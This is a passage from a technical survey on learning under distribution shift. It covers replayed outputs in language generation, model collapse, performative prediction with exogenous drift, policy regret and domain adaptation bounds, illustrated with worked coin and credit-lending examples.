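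For generation in the limit, Racca and colleagues' Witness Protection algorithm works for every countable class of languages. For each pair of candidate languages, it reserves a string that distinguishes them and never outputs that string while both remain candidates. If the string later appears as an example, it cannot be a replay of the algorithm's own output, so it rules out the candidate that doesn't contain it. For uncountable classes, the guarantee can fail after a single replayed example.

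Proper generation can fail with just four languages. Two contain 0, all negative integers, and either 1 or 2. The other two contain 0, all positive integers, and either −1 or −2. The adversary first shows 0, which belongs to all four. Suppose the generator picks the language with 0, all negative integers, and 1. The adversary then shows −1 and −2, both of which could be replays from that language, followed by all the positive integers. The true language could now be either of the two that contain all positive integers. The generator must eventually output a language contained in both. These two share no negative integers, so that language can't have any, but every language in the class has at least one.

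The successful algorithms resemble methods that developers already use. Witness Protection discards examples that match its own outputs, as developers try to do with data cleaning and watermarks (hidden marks that identify generated text). It also withholds certain outputs. Racca and colleagues point out that this may conflict with the aim of producing varied text.

### Evidence on model collapse

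Model collapse is the decline in a generative model's performance when developers repeatedly train new versions on the output of old ones. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it is inevitable with synthetic data alone and typically appears within a few generations if each round adds too little real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained successive small language models on children's stories. The error rose with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the existing data. Image generators still deteriorated slowly when the data accumulated. The paper's theory uses a linear model trained on labels from its predecessors, a setup close to the replay setting without an adversary. That model's error grows in proportion to the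 number of rounds if new labels replace old ones, but stays below a fixed limit if they accumulate.

A bounded error can still be higher than it would be with real data alone. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) study real and synthetic data that have the same P(X) and differ only in how labels relate to features. They find that a synthetic share of even 1 per cent can stop larger training sets from improving the model. In their simplest case, with unlimited data, the remaining error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so at 1 per cent it is a ten-thousandth of its value with synthetic data alone. Dohmatob and colleagues count this as collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that keeps growing, so the two results do not conflict. *Position* (2025) finds eight definitions of the term in use and argues that the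 best-known predictions of collapse rely on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all earlier data.

It remains unclear how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. In a simulation in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the distribution stayed stable when 90 per cent of each round's data was fresh. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of real data do not prevent collapse, but that sufficient human data can. The largest experiment here, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), trained more than 1,000 language models but covered only one round of training on synthetic text. With large data budgets, training on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on ordinary web text alone.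 Training only on textbook-style text written by a model gave notably worse results. The type of synthetic data therefore matters as well as the amount, but the experiment does not show how errors build up over repeated rounds.

### What the worst case leaves out

The theorems on replayed labels assume an adversary that can choose which old label to show. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that real models rarely behave like this and suggest three more realistic versions. In one, old models assign labels at random according to their estimated probabilities, so the adversary cannot choose the label. In another, a label can return only after several earlier hypotheses have agreed on it. If the platform required two hypotheses to agree, the next label for a score of 3 in the halving example would have to be correct, because only one hypothesis has given each label so far.

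The third version gives the learner a known number of true labels, as when a platform has people audit a small share of its data. The present theory has no audited labels, though a single one would free the halving learner from its trap. If a person verified the label of one post with a score of 3, the adversary could no longer keep both possibilities open.

The closure algorithm also requires the true labels to be free of errors. Suppose the real cutoff is 6, and a moderator mistakenly marks a post with a score of 2 as a violation. The cautious learner then predicts 1 for every score of 2 or higher. It ignores every later 0 on posts it labels 1, so it keeps removing acceptable posts with scores from 2 to 5. It would also keep removing newly acceptable posts if the platform raised its cutoff, since this learner can only lower its own.

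Several mathematical questions remain open. Every finite class has a finite Extended Threshold dimension, but Dmitriev and colleagues have no precise description of which infinite classes do. There is also no general way to tell whether some starting rule would make a class intersection-closed. When cases are random, the upper and lower bounds for intersection-closed classes still differ by a factor of d, and Dmitriev and colleagues believe the lower bound for other classes is too low.

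Racca and colleagues assume that a language generator's outputs return word for word, but people edit and paraphrase generated text or mix it with their own. A generator could not recognise such text by comparing it with a list of its past outputs. The results also cover only deterministic generators, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. Racca and colleagues suggest that the failure with four languages might disappear if the adversary could replay only a randomly chosen string.

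## What can a learner guarantee when both kinds of drift occur?

The guarantees for retraining assume that the data change only in response to the learner, while those for tracking assume that the learner has no effect on the data. Neither set of guarantees applies to a lender whose surcharges add to defaults during a recession.

Lee and Zrnic call this case partially performative prediction. If the learner deploys model θ in round t, the data come from

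D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t

Here D(θ) is the distribution map, which stays fixed, and P_t is a distribution that the learner cannot affect. The weight α_t, between 0 and 1, is the share of the data drawn from P_t. For the lender, a share α_t of applicants might ignore its model while the rest respond to it. Setting α_t to 0 gives ordinary performative prediction, and setting it to 1 gives purely exogenous drift.

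The biased coin splits in the same way. Suppose the probability that Y = 1 is ½ + (0.02 + 1.2θ)X in the part that responds and ½ + m_tX in the outside part. Predictions are again ½ + θX, with θ between −0.4 and 0.4 so that every probability is valid. The loss is half the squared error, so the curvature μ and the smoothness β are both 1. The sensitivity ε is 1.2, so the response is strong.

### Targets that move

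With α = 0.5, retraining gives

θ_{t+1} = 0.5(0.02 + 1.2θ_t) + 0.5m_t = 0.01 + 0.5m_t + 0.6θ_t

and the stable model is

θ_t^PS = 0.025 + 1.25m_t

Whenever m_t changes, the stable model changes too, and in general so does the optimal one. The learner can no longer settle on a single model, so Lee and Zrnic compare it with a sequence of stable or optimal models. The path length is the total distance between consecutive models in the sequence, which is Σ_t ‖θ_t^PS − θ_{t+1}^PS‖ for stable models and Σ_t ‖θ_t^PO − θ_{t+1}^PO‖ for optimal ones.

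Writing PR_t(θ) for the expected loss on D_t(θ), the two measures of success are

Stability regret = Σ_t [PR_t(θ_t) − PR_t(θ_t^PS)]

Optimality regret = Σ_t [PR_t(θ_t) − PR_t(θ_t^PO)]

Both are forms of dynamic regret. Like policy regret, they judge each comparison model on the data its own deployment would have produced.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, for any fixed distribution map, an online algorithm converges to performative stability if its static regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. When the target moves, a learner can have low static regret and still perform poorly. Suppose every outcome is 0 for 500 rounds and 1 for the next 500. A learner that always predicts ½ has no static regret under squared loss, but its loss is 0.25 per round, almost all of which it could avoid by following the change.

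Stability regret also has a weakness, because it can be negative when a learner happens to be near the optimum and beats the stable model.

### Why retraining can keep up

Lee and Zrnic's bound for retraining extends the earlier convergence proof:

1. Under any two models θ and φ, the outside part of the data is the same. Only the remaining share can differ, so the distance between D_t(θ) and D_t(φ) is at most (1 − α_t)ε‖θ − φ‖.
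2. The proof for plain retraining then applies with (1 − α_t)ε in place of ε. One retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most ρ_t = (1 − α_t)εβ/μ.
3. Before the next round, the stable model moves by some distance Δ_t. If e_t is the learner's distance from it in round t, then e_{t+1} ≤ ρ_t e_t + Δ_t.
4. Let ρ be the largest of the factors ρ_t, and suppose it is below 1. Adding up the inequality over all rounds gives Σ_t e_t ≤ (e_1 + path length)/(1 − ρ).
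5. If the performative risk changes by at most L per unit of distance, the stability regret is at most L(e_1 + path length)/(1 − ρ).

The regret is therefore of order one plus the path length if ε < μ/((1 − α_min)β), where α_min is the smallest outside share in any round.

For the coin with α = 0, the factor is 1.2 and the guarantee fails. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.02, 0.044 and 0.073 in the first three updates and reaches the limit of 0.4 at the ninth. A learner that started below −0.1 would end up at −0.4. With a constant α of 0.5, the factor is 0.6, and retraining converges to the stable model from any starting point. In this example, any constant α above one-sixth is enough for convergence.

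The path length depends on how fast the outside world changes. Lee and Zrnic show that

Δ_t ≤ β/(μ − (1 − α_t)εβ) · (α_t W₁(P_t, P_{t+1}) + |α_t − α_{t+1}| · C)

where C bounds the distance between the responding and outside parts of the data. With α constant at 0.5, the second term is zero and the first is 0.5/(1 − 0.6) = 1.25 times the outside drift. The coin reaches this bound exactly, since its stable model moves by 1.25 whenever m_t moves by 1.

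The second term is there because the stable model can move even if neither part of the data changes. If m_t stays at 0 and the outside share rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the coin's stable model falls from 0.025 to about 0.015.

Under steady drift, the path length and the bound on regret both grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. Retraining keeps the average excess loss limited but does not remove it. The average vanishes only if the target slows down. For example, if the outside share fades like 1/√t, the regret is at most of order √T, even if P_t keeps jumping within a bounded range. But a fading outside share eventually becomes too small to counteract strong feedback, so this result requires the original condition, ε < μ/β.

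### Does outside drift help or hurt?

A larger outside share weakens the feedback but gives more weight to the part that drifts. Suppose m_t rises by 0.1 percentage points per round. For a constant α, the stable model moves by 0.1α/(1 − ρ) points per round, and the retrained model eventually trails it by a steady 0.1α/(1 − ρ)² points. The table compares a weak response with the strong one.

| Outside share α | Factor, ε = 0.25 | Lag, in percentage points | Factor, ε = 1.2 | Lag, in percentage points |
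|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.2 | No convergence |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

A smaller outside share reduces the lag when the response is weak, but a larger share reduces it when the response is strong, even though the outside part is the only source of drift. Near the point where retraining stops converging, feedback amplifies a small outside trend many times.

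For a learner that aims at the optimal model, feedback causes a different problem. Lee and Zrnic show that, under an extra condition on the distribution map, the performative risk has curvature of at least

μ − 2(1 − α_t)εβ

If this is negative, the risk may not be convex, and a search that follows its slope may stop at the wrong model. With ε = 1.2, the outside share must be at least 0.58 to guarantee convexity, compared with about 0.17 for retraining to converge.

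At α = 0.5, the coin falls between the two limits. Its performative risk is ⅛ − cθ − 0.1θ², where c = 0.01 + 0.5m_t. This function is concave in θ, so the optimum is always at one end of the allowed range, at 0.4 if c is positive and at −0.4 if c is negative. If m_t drifts from −0.01 to −0.03, the stable model moves only from 0.0125 to −0.0125, but the optimum jumps from 0.4 to −0.4, and its prediction for X = 1 drops from 90 to 10 per cent. The path length of the optimal models can therefore be large even when the outside world hardly changes.

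### Learning from samples

Lee and Zrnic also analyse methods that take gradient steps instead of retraining fully, some of which use samples. In the table, d is the number of parameters, and the bounds omit constants.

| Method | Target | Bound on regret | Average regret vanishes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining, or one exact gradient step per round | Stable model | 1 + path length | The path length grows more slowly than T |
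| Lazy deployment, with ever more examples per round | Stable model | Sampling error + path length | The path length grows more slowly than T |
| Greedy deployment, with one example per round | Stable model | √T, if movements shrink at least as fast as t^(−3/2) | Movements shrink like t^(−b) with b > 1 |
| Two models compared in each round | Optimal model | d√T · (1 + path length) | The path length grows more slowly than √T |
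| One slightly altered model per round | Optimal model | √d · T^(3/4) · (1 + path length) | The path length grows more slowly than T^(1/4) |

Greedy deployment has a weak guarantee here because its step sizes shrink like 1/t. Shrinking steps suit a fixed target, but they eventually become too small to follow one that keeps moving. Lee and Zrnic do not know whether a better analysis would close the gap.

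Lazy deployment avoids the problem but needs more data. The number of examples in round t must grow like t² to keep the total sampling error down to order log T. If the first round uses one example, the total over 1,000 rounds is about 334 million. The theory also treats P_t as fixed within a round, but if applicants arrive at a steady rate, later rounds take longer and the economy has more time to change during each one.

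The last two methods require the performative risk to be convex. They estimate its slope by trying altered models, because the learner does not know how the data would change under a new model. In the first, the learner picks a random direction, moves the model slightly forwards along it for half the population and slightly backwards for the other half, and compares the losses. In the second, the learner tries only one altered model per round and observes one case, which gives a much noisier estimate.

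The bounds for learners that seek the optimum multiply the path length by a power of T, whereas the bound for retraining, which seeks stability, only adds it. The guarantees therefore allow much less outside drift for the first kind of learner.

### A credit-scoring simulation

Lee and Zrnic tested the stability results on a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, using a model with 17 parameters. They fitted a normal distribution to 1,500 of the records and simulated a strategic response, in which people adjust features such as spending and payment history to improve their scores, while age and marital status stay fixed. The outside drift came from a second population that did not respond to the model.

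The outside share was either 1 throughout or started at 1 and fell at various speeds. Its effect depended on how P_t behaved:

- When the mean of P_t jumped to a new random position every round, regret was lower the faster the outside share fell. The latest data say little about the next jump, so retraining is always a step behind.
- When P_t stayed fixed, the order reversed, and an outside share of 1 gave the lowest regret. The difference was clear for full retraining and smaller for the gradient methods.

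Both results agree with the theory, but the simulation did not test the theory's most striking prediction, that outside data can make retraining converge even when feedback is strong. Each adjustable feature moved by only 0.1 times its weight in the model, and Lee and Zrnic note that the condition for convergence already held. A second simulation, with artificial data, used a sensitivity of 0.3 and also met the condition.

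The simulated response also changes features and leaves labels fixed, so it is not a case of outcome performativity. The simulation multiplies each person's features by their label, +1 or −1, before shifting them, so a shift that raises the scores of people with one label lowers the scores of people with the other. Real applicants in both groups, however, would try to raise their scores.

### When the two sources interact

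In the mixture, the outside world cannot change how people respond to the model. In the earlier example, the surcharge raises the default rate among self-employed applicants from 20 to 30 per cent. In a recession, however, its effect might double, raising the rate from 25 to 45 per cent, because people with less income find the surcharge harder to pay.

A change in P_t cannot produce this, since it adds the same amount to both rates. A fall in α_t would strengthen the response, but in the same proportion for every group, so the effect on salaried applicants would have to double too. The mixture also leaves out the effects of past deployments and the reactions of outsiders, such as a competing lender that changes its rates in response to the learner.

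Earlier work on time-varying, decision-dependent optimization allows for interaction by letting the whole distribution map change. *Online Projected Gradient Descent for Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Wood, Bianchin and Dall'Anese, 2021) studies a learner that takes one gradient step per round while the map, the loss and the allowed range of θ all vary. If each step multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most λ < 1, and that model moves by at most φ per round, the learner's distance from it eventually stays within about φ/(1 − λ). The paper applies the method to a simulated fleet of charging electric vehicles.

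In one of their examples, the optimum can move while the stable model stays fixed. The loss is θ² + Z, where Z has mean k_tθ. On any fixed dataset, Z adds the same amount to the loss of every model, so retraining always chooses θ = 0. The optimum is −k_t/2, so it moves when outside causes change k_t, the strength of the response. Low stability regret would then not indicate how well the learner follows the optimum.

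*Online Saddle Point Tracking with Decision-Dependent Data* (2022) extends this approach to problems in which one set of decisions minimizes a cost and another maximizes it.

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, put a single limit on both kinds of change:

W₁(D(s, θ), D(t, φ)) ≤ δ|s − t| + ε‖θ − φ‖

where D(t, θ) is the distribution in round t under model θ. The first term is the exogenous drift, at most δ per round, and the second is the response to the model. If εβ < μ, there is one stable model in each round, and it moves by at most δβ/(μ − εβ) per round.

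Lee and Zrnic's mixture with a constant α fits this limit, with (1 − α)ε as the sensitivity and α times the movement of P_t as the drift. Substituting these values gives their bound on the stable model's movement. Outside data therefore help retraining only by reducing the share of cases that respond to the model. A recession that affects all applicants doesn't help if they all still respond to the surcharge. For example, if the coin's probability were ½ + (m_t + 1.2θ)X for every case, the factor would remain 1.2 however m_t changed.

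Cutler and colleagues also allow for noise. With one example per round and a constant step size η, the expected squared distance to the stable model is at most of order

(1 − μ̄η)^t · e_0² + ησ²/μ̄ + (Δ/(μ̄η))²

Here e_0 is the initial distance, σ² measures the noise in the gradients, Δ is the stable model's movement per round, and μ̄ = μ − εβ is the curvature left after subtracting the feedback. The first term fades with time. The other two depend on the step size in opposite ways, because small steps average out the noise but fall behind the target. The same trade-off arises when choosing a window for classical drift. For slow drift, the best step size gives a distance of order Δ^(1/3), the same exponent as in the classical case.

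Feedback makes tracking harder by reducing μ̄, which also increases Δ. With μ = β = 1 and the same outside drift, raising ε from 0 to 0.5 doubles the bound on the distance. A learner can reach this level of error sooner by starting with larger steps and reducing them towards the best size. Cutler and colleagues prove versions of these bounds that hold with high probability, since a real learner cannot average over repeated runs of the same drift.

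### A shared budget for drift

All these tracking results require feedback weak enough for repeated retraining to converge. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, avoids that condition by asking the easier question of how well a learner's recorded losses predict its losses on the next round's data. The paper measures this by the gap between the learner's average recorded loss over T rounds and the average expected loss of its deployed models, each evaluated on the following round's distribution.

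Zaichyk measures drift by the Fisher–Rao distance, which is larger when data can more easily tell two distributions apart. For a coin, a rise from 50 to 55 per cent is a distance of about 0.10, while a rise from 90 to 95 per cent is about 0.19. Each round's movement has two parts:

- d_t is the exogenous part, the distance the distribution would move if the learner took no action.
- κ_t is the policy-sensitive part, the extra movement that the learner's action causes, to a first approximation.

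The drift budget is C_T = Σ_t (d_t + aκ_t), where the constant a converts the second part to the scale of the first. Zaichyk proves that the expected gap is at most of order

1/√T + C_T/T

plus a remainder that is small if the learner's actions are small. The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more rounds, and the second is the average drift per round. If the budget grows by 0.05 per round, the drift term overtakes the sampling term after about 400 rounds, ignoring constants, and further data hardly narrow the gap.

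No better rate is possible in general. Zaichyk's proof uses a coin whose probability of heads alternates between two values, and a learner that always deploys the model whose loss is about to rise. The learner's actions cause all the drift in this example, but the gap would be the same if an outside cause changed the probability in the same way.

The budget adds the sizes of the two parts and ignores their directions. If a recession raises defaults by 2 percentage points and a lower interest rate reduces them by 2, the distribution may hardly move, but the budget counts both changes. A small gap also does not mean the model is good, since a useless model in a stable world has predictable losses.

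Zaichyk also proves that when the distribution makes many brief excursions, each a small step up or down before returning, the recorded data cannot determine the next round's loss more accurately than order C_T/T. The directions of the steps change the learner's future loss by an amount proportional to the step size. The evidence about the directions is proportional to the square of the step size, so for small steps it is too weak to reveal them.

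In a simulation with normal distributions, the average change in loss between rounds was nearly proportional to C_T/T, whether the drift came from outside, from the learner or from both. Zaichyk fitted the constant a to the results and got about 2.9. Another experiment added simulated feedback to real sales records to test what a monitoring system should track. Changes in the model's predictions alone had a rank correlation of 0.27 with the change in loss from one round to the next. Including order quantity, along with unit cost, sales channel or both, raised the correlation to between 0.62 and 0.64.

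## Is self-caused shift just a special case of concept drift?

Some researchers classify self-caused shift as a kind of concept drift, and others contrast the two. Perdomo and colleagues call concept drift more general because it covers change from any source, and they regard the learner as a common source. In a published table of concept drift applications, they highlighted those where a model's own predictions would naturally cause drift. Examples include fraud detection, where fraudsters adapt to the system, and crime prediction, where extra patrols deter crime in the places a model flags. Gower-Winter and colleagues explicitly treat "performative drift" as a subset of concept drift and call drift from all other sources "intrinsic". Fybish and Susnjak also describe performative drift as a subtype.

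Lee and Zrnic distinguish performative prediction from classical models, which treat shift as coming from outside the learner. Dmitriev and colleagues stress that replayed labels mislead classical algorithms.

Both positions can be right, because they concern different things. The claim that self-caused shift is a subset of concept drift is about which sequences of distributions can occur. Any sequence that a learner causes could also have come from outside causes, as the earlier comparison of the coin with an outside trend showed. Lee and Zrnic, like Dmitriev and colleagues, are concerned with what the learner controls, which depends on what the data would have been if the learner had deployed other models.

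Exogenous drift is a special case of drift that can depend on the learner's deployed models. A rule that gives the distribution in round t for every possible history of deployed models can describe any response to the learner. Drift is exogenous when the distribution in round t is the same for every history. Classifying a self-caused shift as concept drift therefore does not settle whether a guarantee from drift theory still holds for the learner that causes it.

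### Which guarantees carry over

Bounds that assume a sequence fixed in advance, such as Helmbold and Long's, do not apply directly when the learner causes the drift. Their algorithm might still work in that case, but their proof does not cover it.

Bounds against an adaptive adversary apply to self-caused shift, because such an adversary may respond to the learner in any way the setting allows, as Kuh and colleagues' malicious adversary did in 1990. In *Regret Minimization With Concept Drift*, Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues let the adversary choose the distribution of cases and the correct rule after the learner has committed to a hypothesis. The choice may depend on the learner's algorithm and everything that has happened so far.

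Even so, the adversary can move the correct rule only to a similar one, except for a few large jumps, and similar rules can disagree on at most a share λ of cases. Without these limits, the adversary could place every case next to the boundary, choose the direction of drift at random, and make the learner wrong half the time.

Crammer and colleagues' general method restarts an ordinary online learner every m rounds. If the class contains N rules and in each round one of them is exactly right, the best m is about √(ln N/λ), and the average error is of order √(λ ln N). With 22,000 rules and λ = 10⁻⁵, m is about 1,000 and the error is about 0.01, ignoring constants. The worked example for Helmbold and Long's model gave the same figures, with d in place of ln N, although their adversary could not react.

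This guarantee keeps its meaning when the learner causes the drift, because it limits the learner's total errors relative to zero, which no other model could have beaten. With noisy labels, some errors are unavoidable, so the guarantee is only that the learner does almost as well as the best slowly changing sequence of rules on the data that occurred. That may be the wrong comparison if the learner shaped those data.

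### A perfect score for the wrong model

The coin example shows how wrong the comparison can be. Suppose μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25, and a learner deploys the same model for 1,000 rounds. The table gives the learner's static regret, measured on the data it produced, and its policy regret, with the optimal model evaluated on the data that model would have produced. Both use expected losses.

| Model deployed throughout | Total loss | Static regret | Policy regret |
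|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 250 | 40 | 80 |
| θ = 0.267 (stable) | 178.9 | 0 | 8.9 |
| θ = 0.4 (optimal) | 170 | 10 | 0 |

Static regret ranks the stable model above the optimal one. The stable model has no static regret, but its loss is about 0.0089 higher per round.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret to correct this kind of comparison. They let the loss in round t depend on the learner's whole sequence of actions, f_t(x_1, …, x_t), and define

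Policy regret = Σ_t f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y)

where y is a single action repeated from the start. Standard regret instead uses f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y). It imagines that the world reacts to the learner's real past while the learner secretly plays something else.

A learner can lower its standard regret by raising the losses of the alternatives. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the adversary sets the next round's loss to 1 for every action. A learner that keeps repeating that action has almost no regret, since no other action would have done better in those rounds, but it has learned nothing about which actions are good.

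*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) addresses the reverse question of whether low policy regret guarantees low static regret. It does not in the coin example, where the optimal model has no policy regret but its static regret on the recorded data grows by 0.01 every round.

### When the world remembers

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary whose losses depend only on the learner's first action. Suppose the learner has probability p of starting with action y. If it does, every later loss is 1 whatever the learner chooses, and otherwise every later loss is 0. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is about pT, while playing any other action in every round would have given zero loss. Its standard regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

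A lender's first interest rates could give it a reputation that permanently drives away good borrowers. No later choice could repair the damage, and the lender could not have foreseen it from its data.

Guarantees become possible again if the world forgets. An adversary has memory m if the loss depends only on the current action and the m before it. Arora and colleagues convert any algorithm with a standard regret bound R into one with a policy regret bound by grouping rounds into batches of length τ, longer than m:

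1. At the start of a batch, the algorithm chooses an action and repeats it for τ rounds.
2. At the end, it receives the batch's average loss as if that were the loss of a single round.
3. It updates once and chooses the action for the next batch.

The policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the standard regret over the batches, multiplied by τ because each batch lasts τ rounds. The second allows for up to m rounds per batch in which the world is still reacting to the previous action. The third covers rounds left over at the end. If R(J) = √J, m = 1 and T is a million, batches of 100 rounds give a bound of about 20,100, or 0.02 per round. If the batch length grows like T^(1/3), the bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. For the lender, batching means keeping each model until borrowers have adjusted to it, much like lazy deployment.

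The coin has no memory in this sense. Each round's expected loss, PR(θ_t), depends only on the currently deployed model, so policy regret is the sum of PR(θ_t) − PR(θ_PO). If borrowers reacted to last month's model, the memory would be one month. In stateful performative prediction, the effect of old models fades but never ends. *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory* (2022) bounds policy regret in such a case, where the influence of a model from s rounds ago shrinks like ρ^s. The paper's measure of effective memory is at most on the order of 1/(1 − ρ)², so raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 quadruples that limit.

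### What low static regret does guarantee

Low static regret still guarantees stability. Farina and Perdomo prove this in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. Their proof places no limit on how strongly or abruptly people respond, and it allows predictions to change both features and outcomes. The result applies to a mixture, in which the learner picks one of its models θ_1, …, θ_T at random each time it deploys. The mixture is stable if no single model has lower expected loss on the data the mixture produces.

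The proof compares the learner with any fixed model θ′:

1. In round t, the example z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t), given everything that happened before. The difference between the two models' losses on z_t therefore equals, on average, the difference between their expected losses on D(θ_t).
2. The algorithm's regret bound limits the sum of these differences on the recorded examples. It applies even though z_t depends on θ_t, because it holds against adaptive adversaries.
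3. Dividing by T shows that, on average, θ′ can beat the mixture by at most Regret/T on the mixture's own data.

The comparison model θ′ never affects the data, which is why the result is stability and not optimality.

Suppose that after every flip, the coin's learner refits θ to all past flips, with θ between 0 and ½. The bound then implies that after 1,000 flips, no single model can beat the mixture by more than about 0.008 per round in expectation.

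A mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. In the earlier example, where the outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise, retraining on only the latest data never settles. Retraining on all past data gives 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on, converging to ½. About half of the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0, and no fixed prediction does better than ½ on such data.

The result also extends to several learners. Earlier theory required the combined feedback to be weak, a condition that would fail with four lenders if each lender's own convergence factor were 0.5. Farina and Perdomo show that, for any number of lenders, the mixture of all their past combinations of models is stable if every lender's static regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They prove a similar result for data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, a setting that includes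 Lee and Zrnic's mix of endogenous and exogenous drift.

Using a mixture means deploying many models, so *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), also by Farina and Perdomo, examines how few deployments are enough. It finds stable mixtures in a small number of deployments, using methods developed for minimax problems, where one side minimizes a quantity that the other maximizes.

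However, Farina and Perdomo note that in some cases the stable solution has the highest performative risk of all. In a variant of the coin example, let μ = 0 and ε = 0.75, with θ between −½ and ½, so that the feature alone carries no information about the outcome but predictions strongly affect it. The performative risk is ¼ − ½θ². Retraining converges to θ = 0, where the risk is 0.25, the highest possible value. At θ = ½, the risk is 0.125. The model then predicts Y = 1 with certainty whenever X = 1, and it is right 87.5 per cent of the time.

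Low static regret is also not always achievable. If an adversary chooses both features and labels, even simple cutoffs on a continuous score can be impossible to learn. In the intermediate case of hybrid online learning, the features come from a fixed distribution and an adversary picks the labels. This setting covers outcome performativity as a worst case, because labels may react to the learner in any way while P(X) stays fixed.

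*Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2026) reports that earlier algorithms achieve static regret of order √(dT log T) over T rounds for a class of VC dimension d. With d = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 0.012 per round, ignoring constants. But those algorithms can take too long to run. The first efficient algorithm had regret of order √d · T^(3/4), or about 0.1 per round in the same example.

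Okoroafor and colleagues nearly achieve the better rate with an efficient algorithm by requiring the adversary to choose its labelling function from a known class that is not too complex. The algorithm is efficient if there is a fast method for finding the best rule on a given dataset. A fixed response mechanism suits this restriction because the deployed model and the mechanism together determine the average label for each x. But a lender that did not know its mechanism would still have to guess a class that contains the resulting labelling function. The regret is also static, so the guarantee does not ensure that the learner reaches the optimal model.

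### Searching for the optimal model

A learner searching for the optimal model can treat each model as an arm of a bandit, a problem in which the learner chooses one option per round and sees only that option's loss. The loss is then the performative risk, which already includes the response to the model. Perdomo and colleagues point out that any performative prediction problem can become a bandit or reinforcement learning problem in this way. They add that reinforcement learning is itself a case of performative prediction, since an agent's policy determines which states it visits. Each framework can therefore contain the other, so generality is again little help in deciding which is more useful.

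Treating the problem as a bandit discards information. After deploying a model θ, the learner sees examples from D(θ), not just a loss, and can calculate how any other model would have done on those examples. The only unknown is how much the data would change if that other model were deployed. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses these calculations to rule out bad models without deploying them.

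Suppose the coin's learner deploys θ = 0.2 and finds a risk of 0.19. On the same data, θ = −0.3 would have a loss of 0.49. Deploying θ = −0.3 would shift the data, but with ε = 0.25 and θ between −½ and ½, a move of 0.5 can change that loss by at most 0.125. The risk of θ = −0.3 is therefore at least 0.365, so the learner never needs to try it. A bandit algorithm uses only the measured risk of 0.19. It must allow for the greatest possible change in the risk itself, which is 1.125 over the same distance, so it cannot rule out anything.

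Jagadeesan and colleagues measure success by performative regret, which is the same as policy regret when the distribution map has no memory. Their bound is of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

up to logarithms. Here L limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves, and d is now the zooming dimension, which measures how many clearly different models are close to optimal. If the data do not respond at all, ε is 0 and only √T remains, whereas the bandit bound keeps its larger power of T. With a strong response and many parameters, the second term is barely below T, so the search can still be very slow.

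The method does not require the performative risk to be convex. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that methods which converge to stable points generally do not achieve performative regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. In the coin example, regret grows by a steady 0.0089 per round.

### Predicting the shift before deployment

All these methods learn by deploying models. Domain adaptation, the theory of using a model on a population that differs from its training data, instead bounds the error in advance. It normally assumes that the new population does not depend on the model. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, apply its standard bound to the population D(h) that a classifier h itself induces:

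error on D(h) ≤ error on the old data + λ + ½ · divergence

Here λ is the lowest total error on the two populations that any single classifier in the class achieves. The divergence measures how much the rate at which two classifiers disagree can differ between the populations. The formula is the same as in the classical theory because it holds for any two distributions, whatever made them differ.

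If deployment changes only the labels, P(X) is fixed and the divergence is zero. Suppose the lender starts by surcharging no one, then predicts default for the self-employed and surcharges them. That classifier is wrong for 20 per cent of applicants in the old data and 18 per cent after deployment. The best single classifier for both populations predicts that everyone repays, with errors of 8 and 10 per cent, so λ, their sum, is 18 points. The bound on error after deployment is therefore 20 + 0 + 18 = 38 per cent, which is correct but far too high to be informative. The lender also could not have calculated λ before deployment without knowing how borrowers would respond.

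Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound. A classifier's error is at least the gap between the share of cases it labels positive and the share that are positive. If P(X) is fixed, the share it labels positive stays the same. So if deployment moves the true share by 20 percentage points, the classifier must be wrong for at least 10 per cent of cases before or after deployment.

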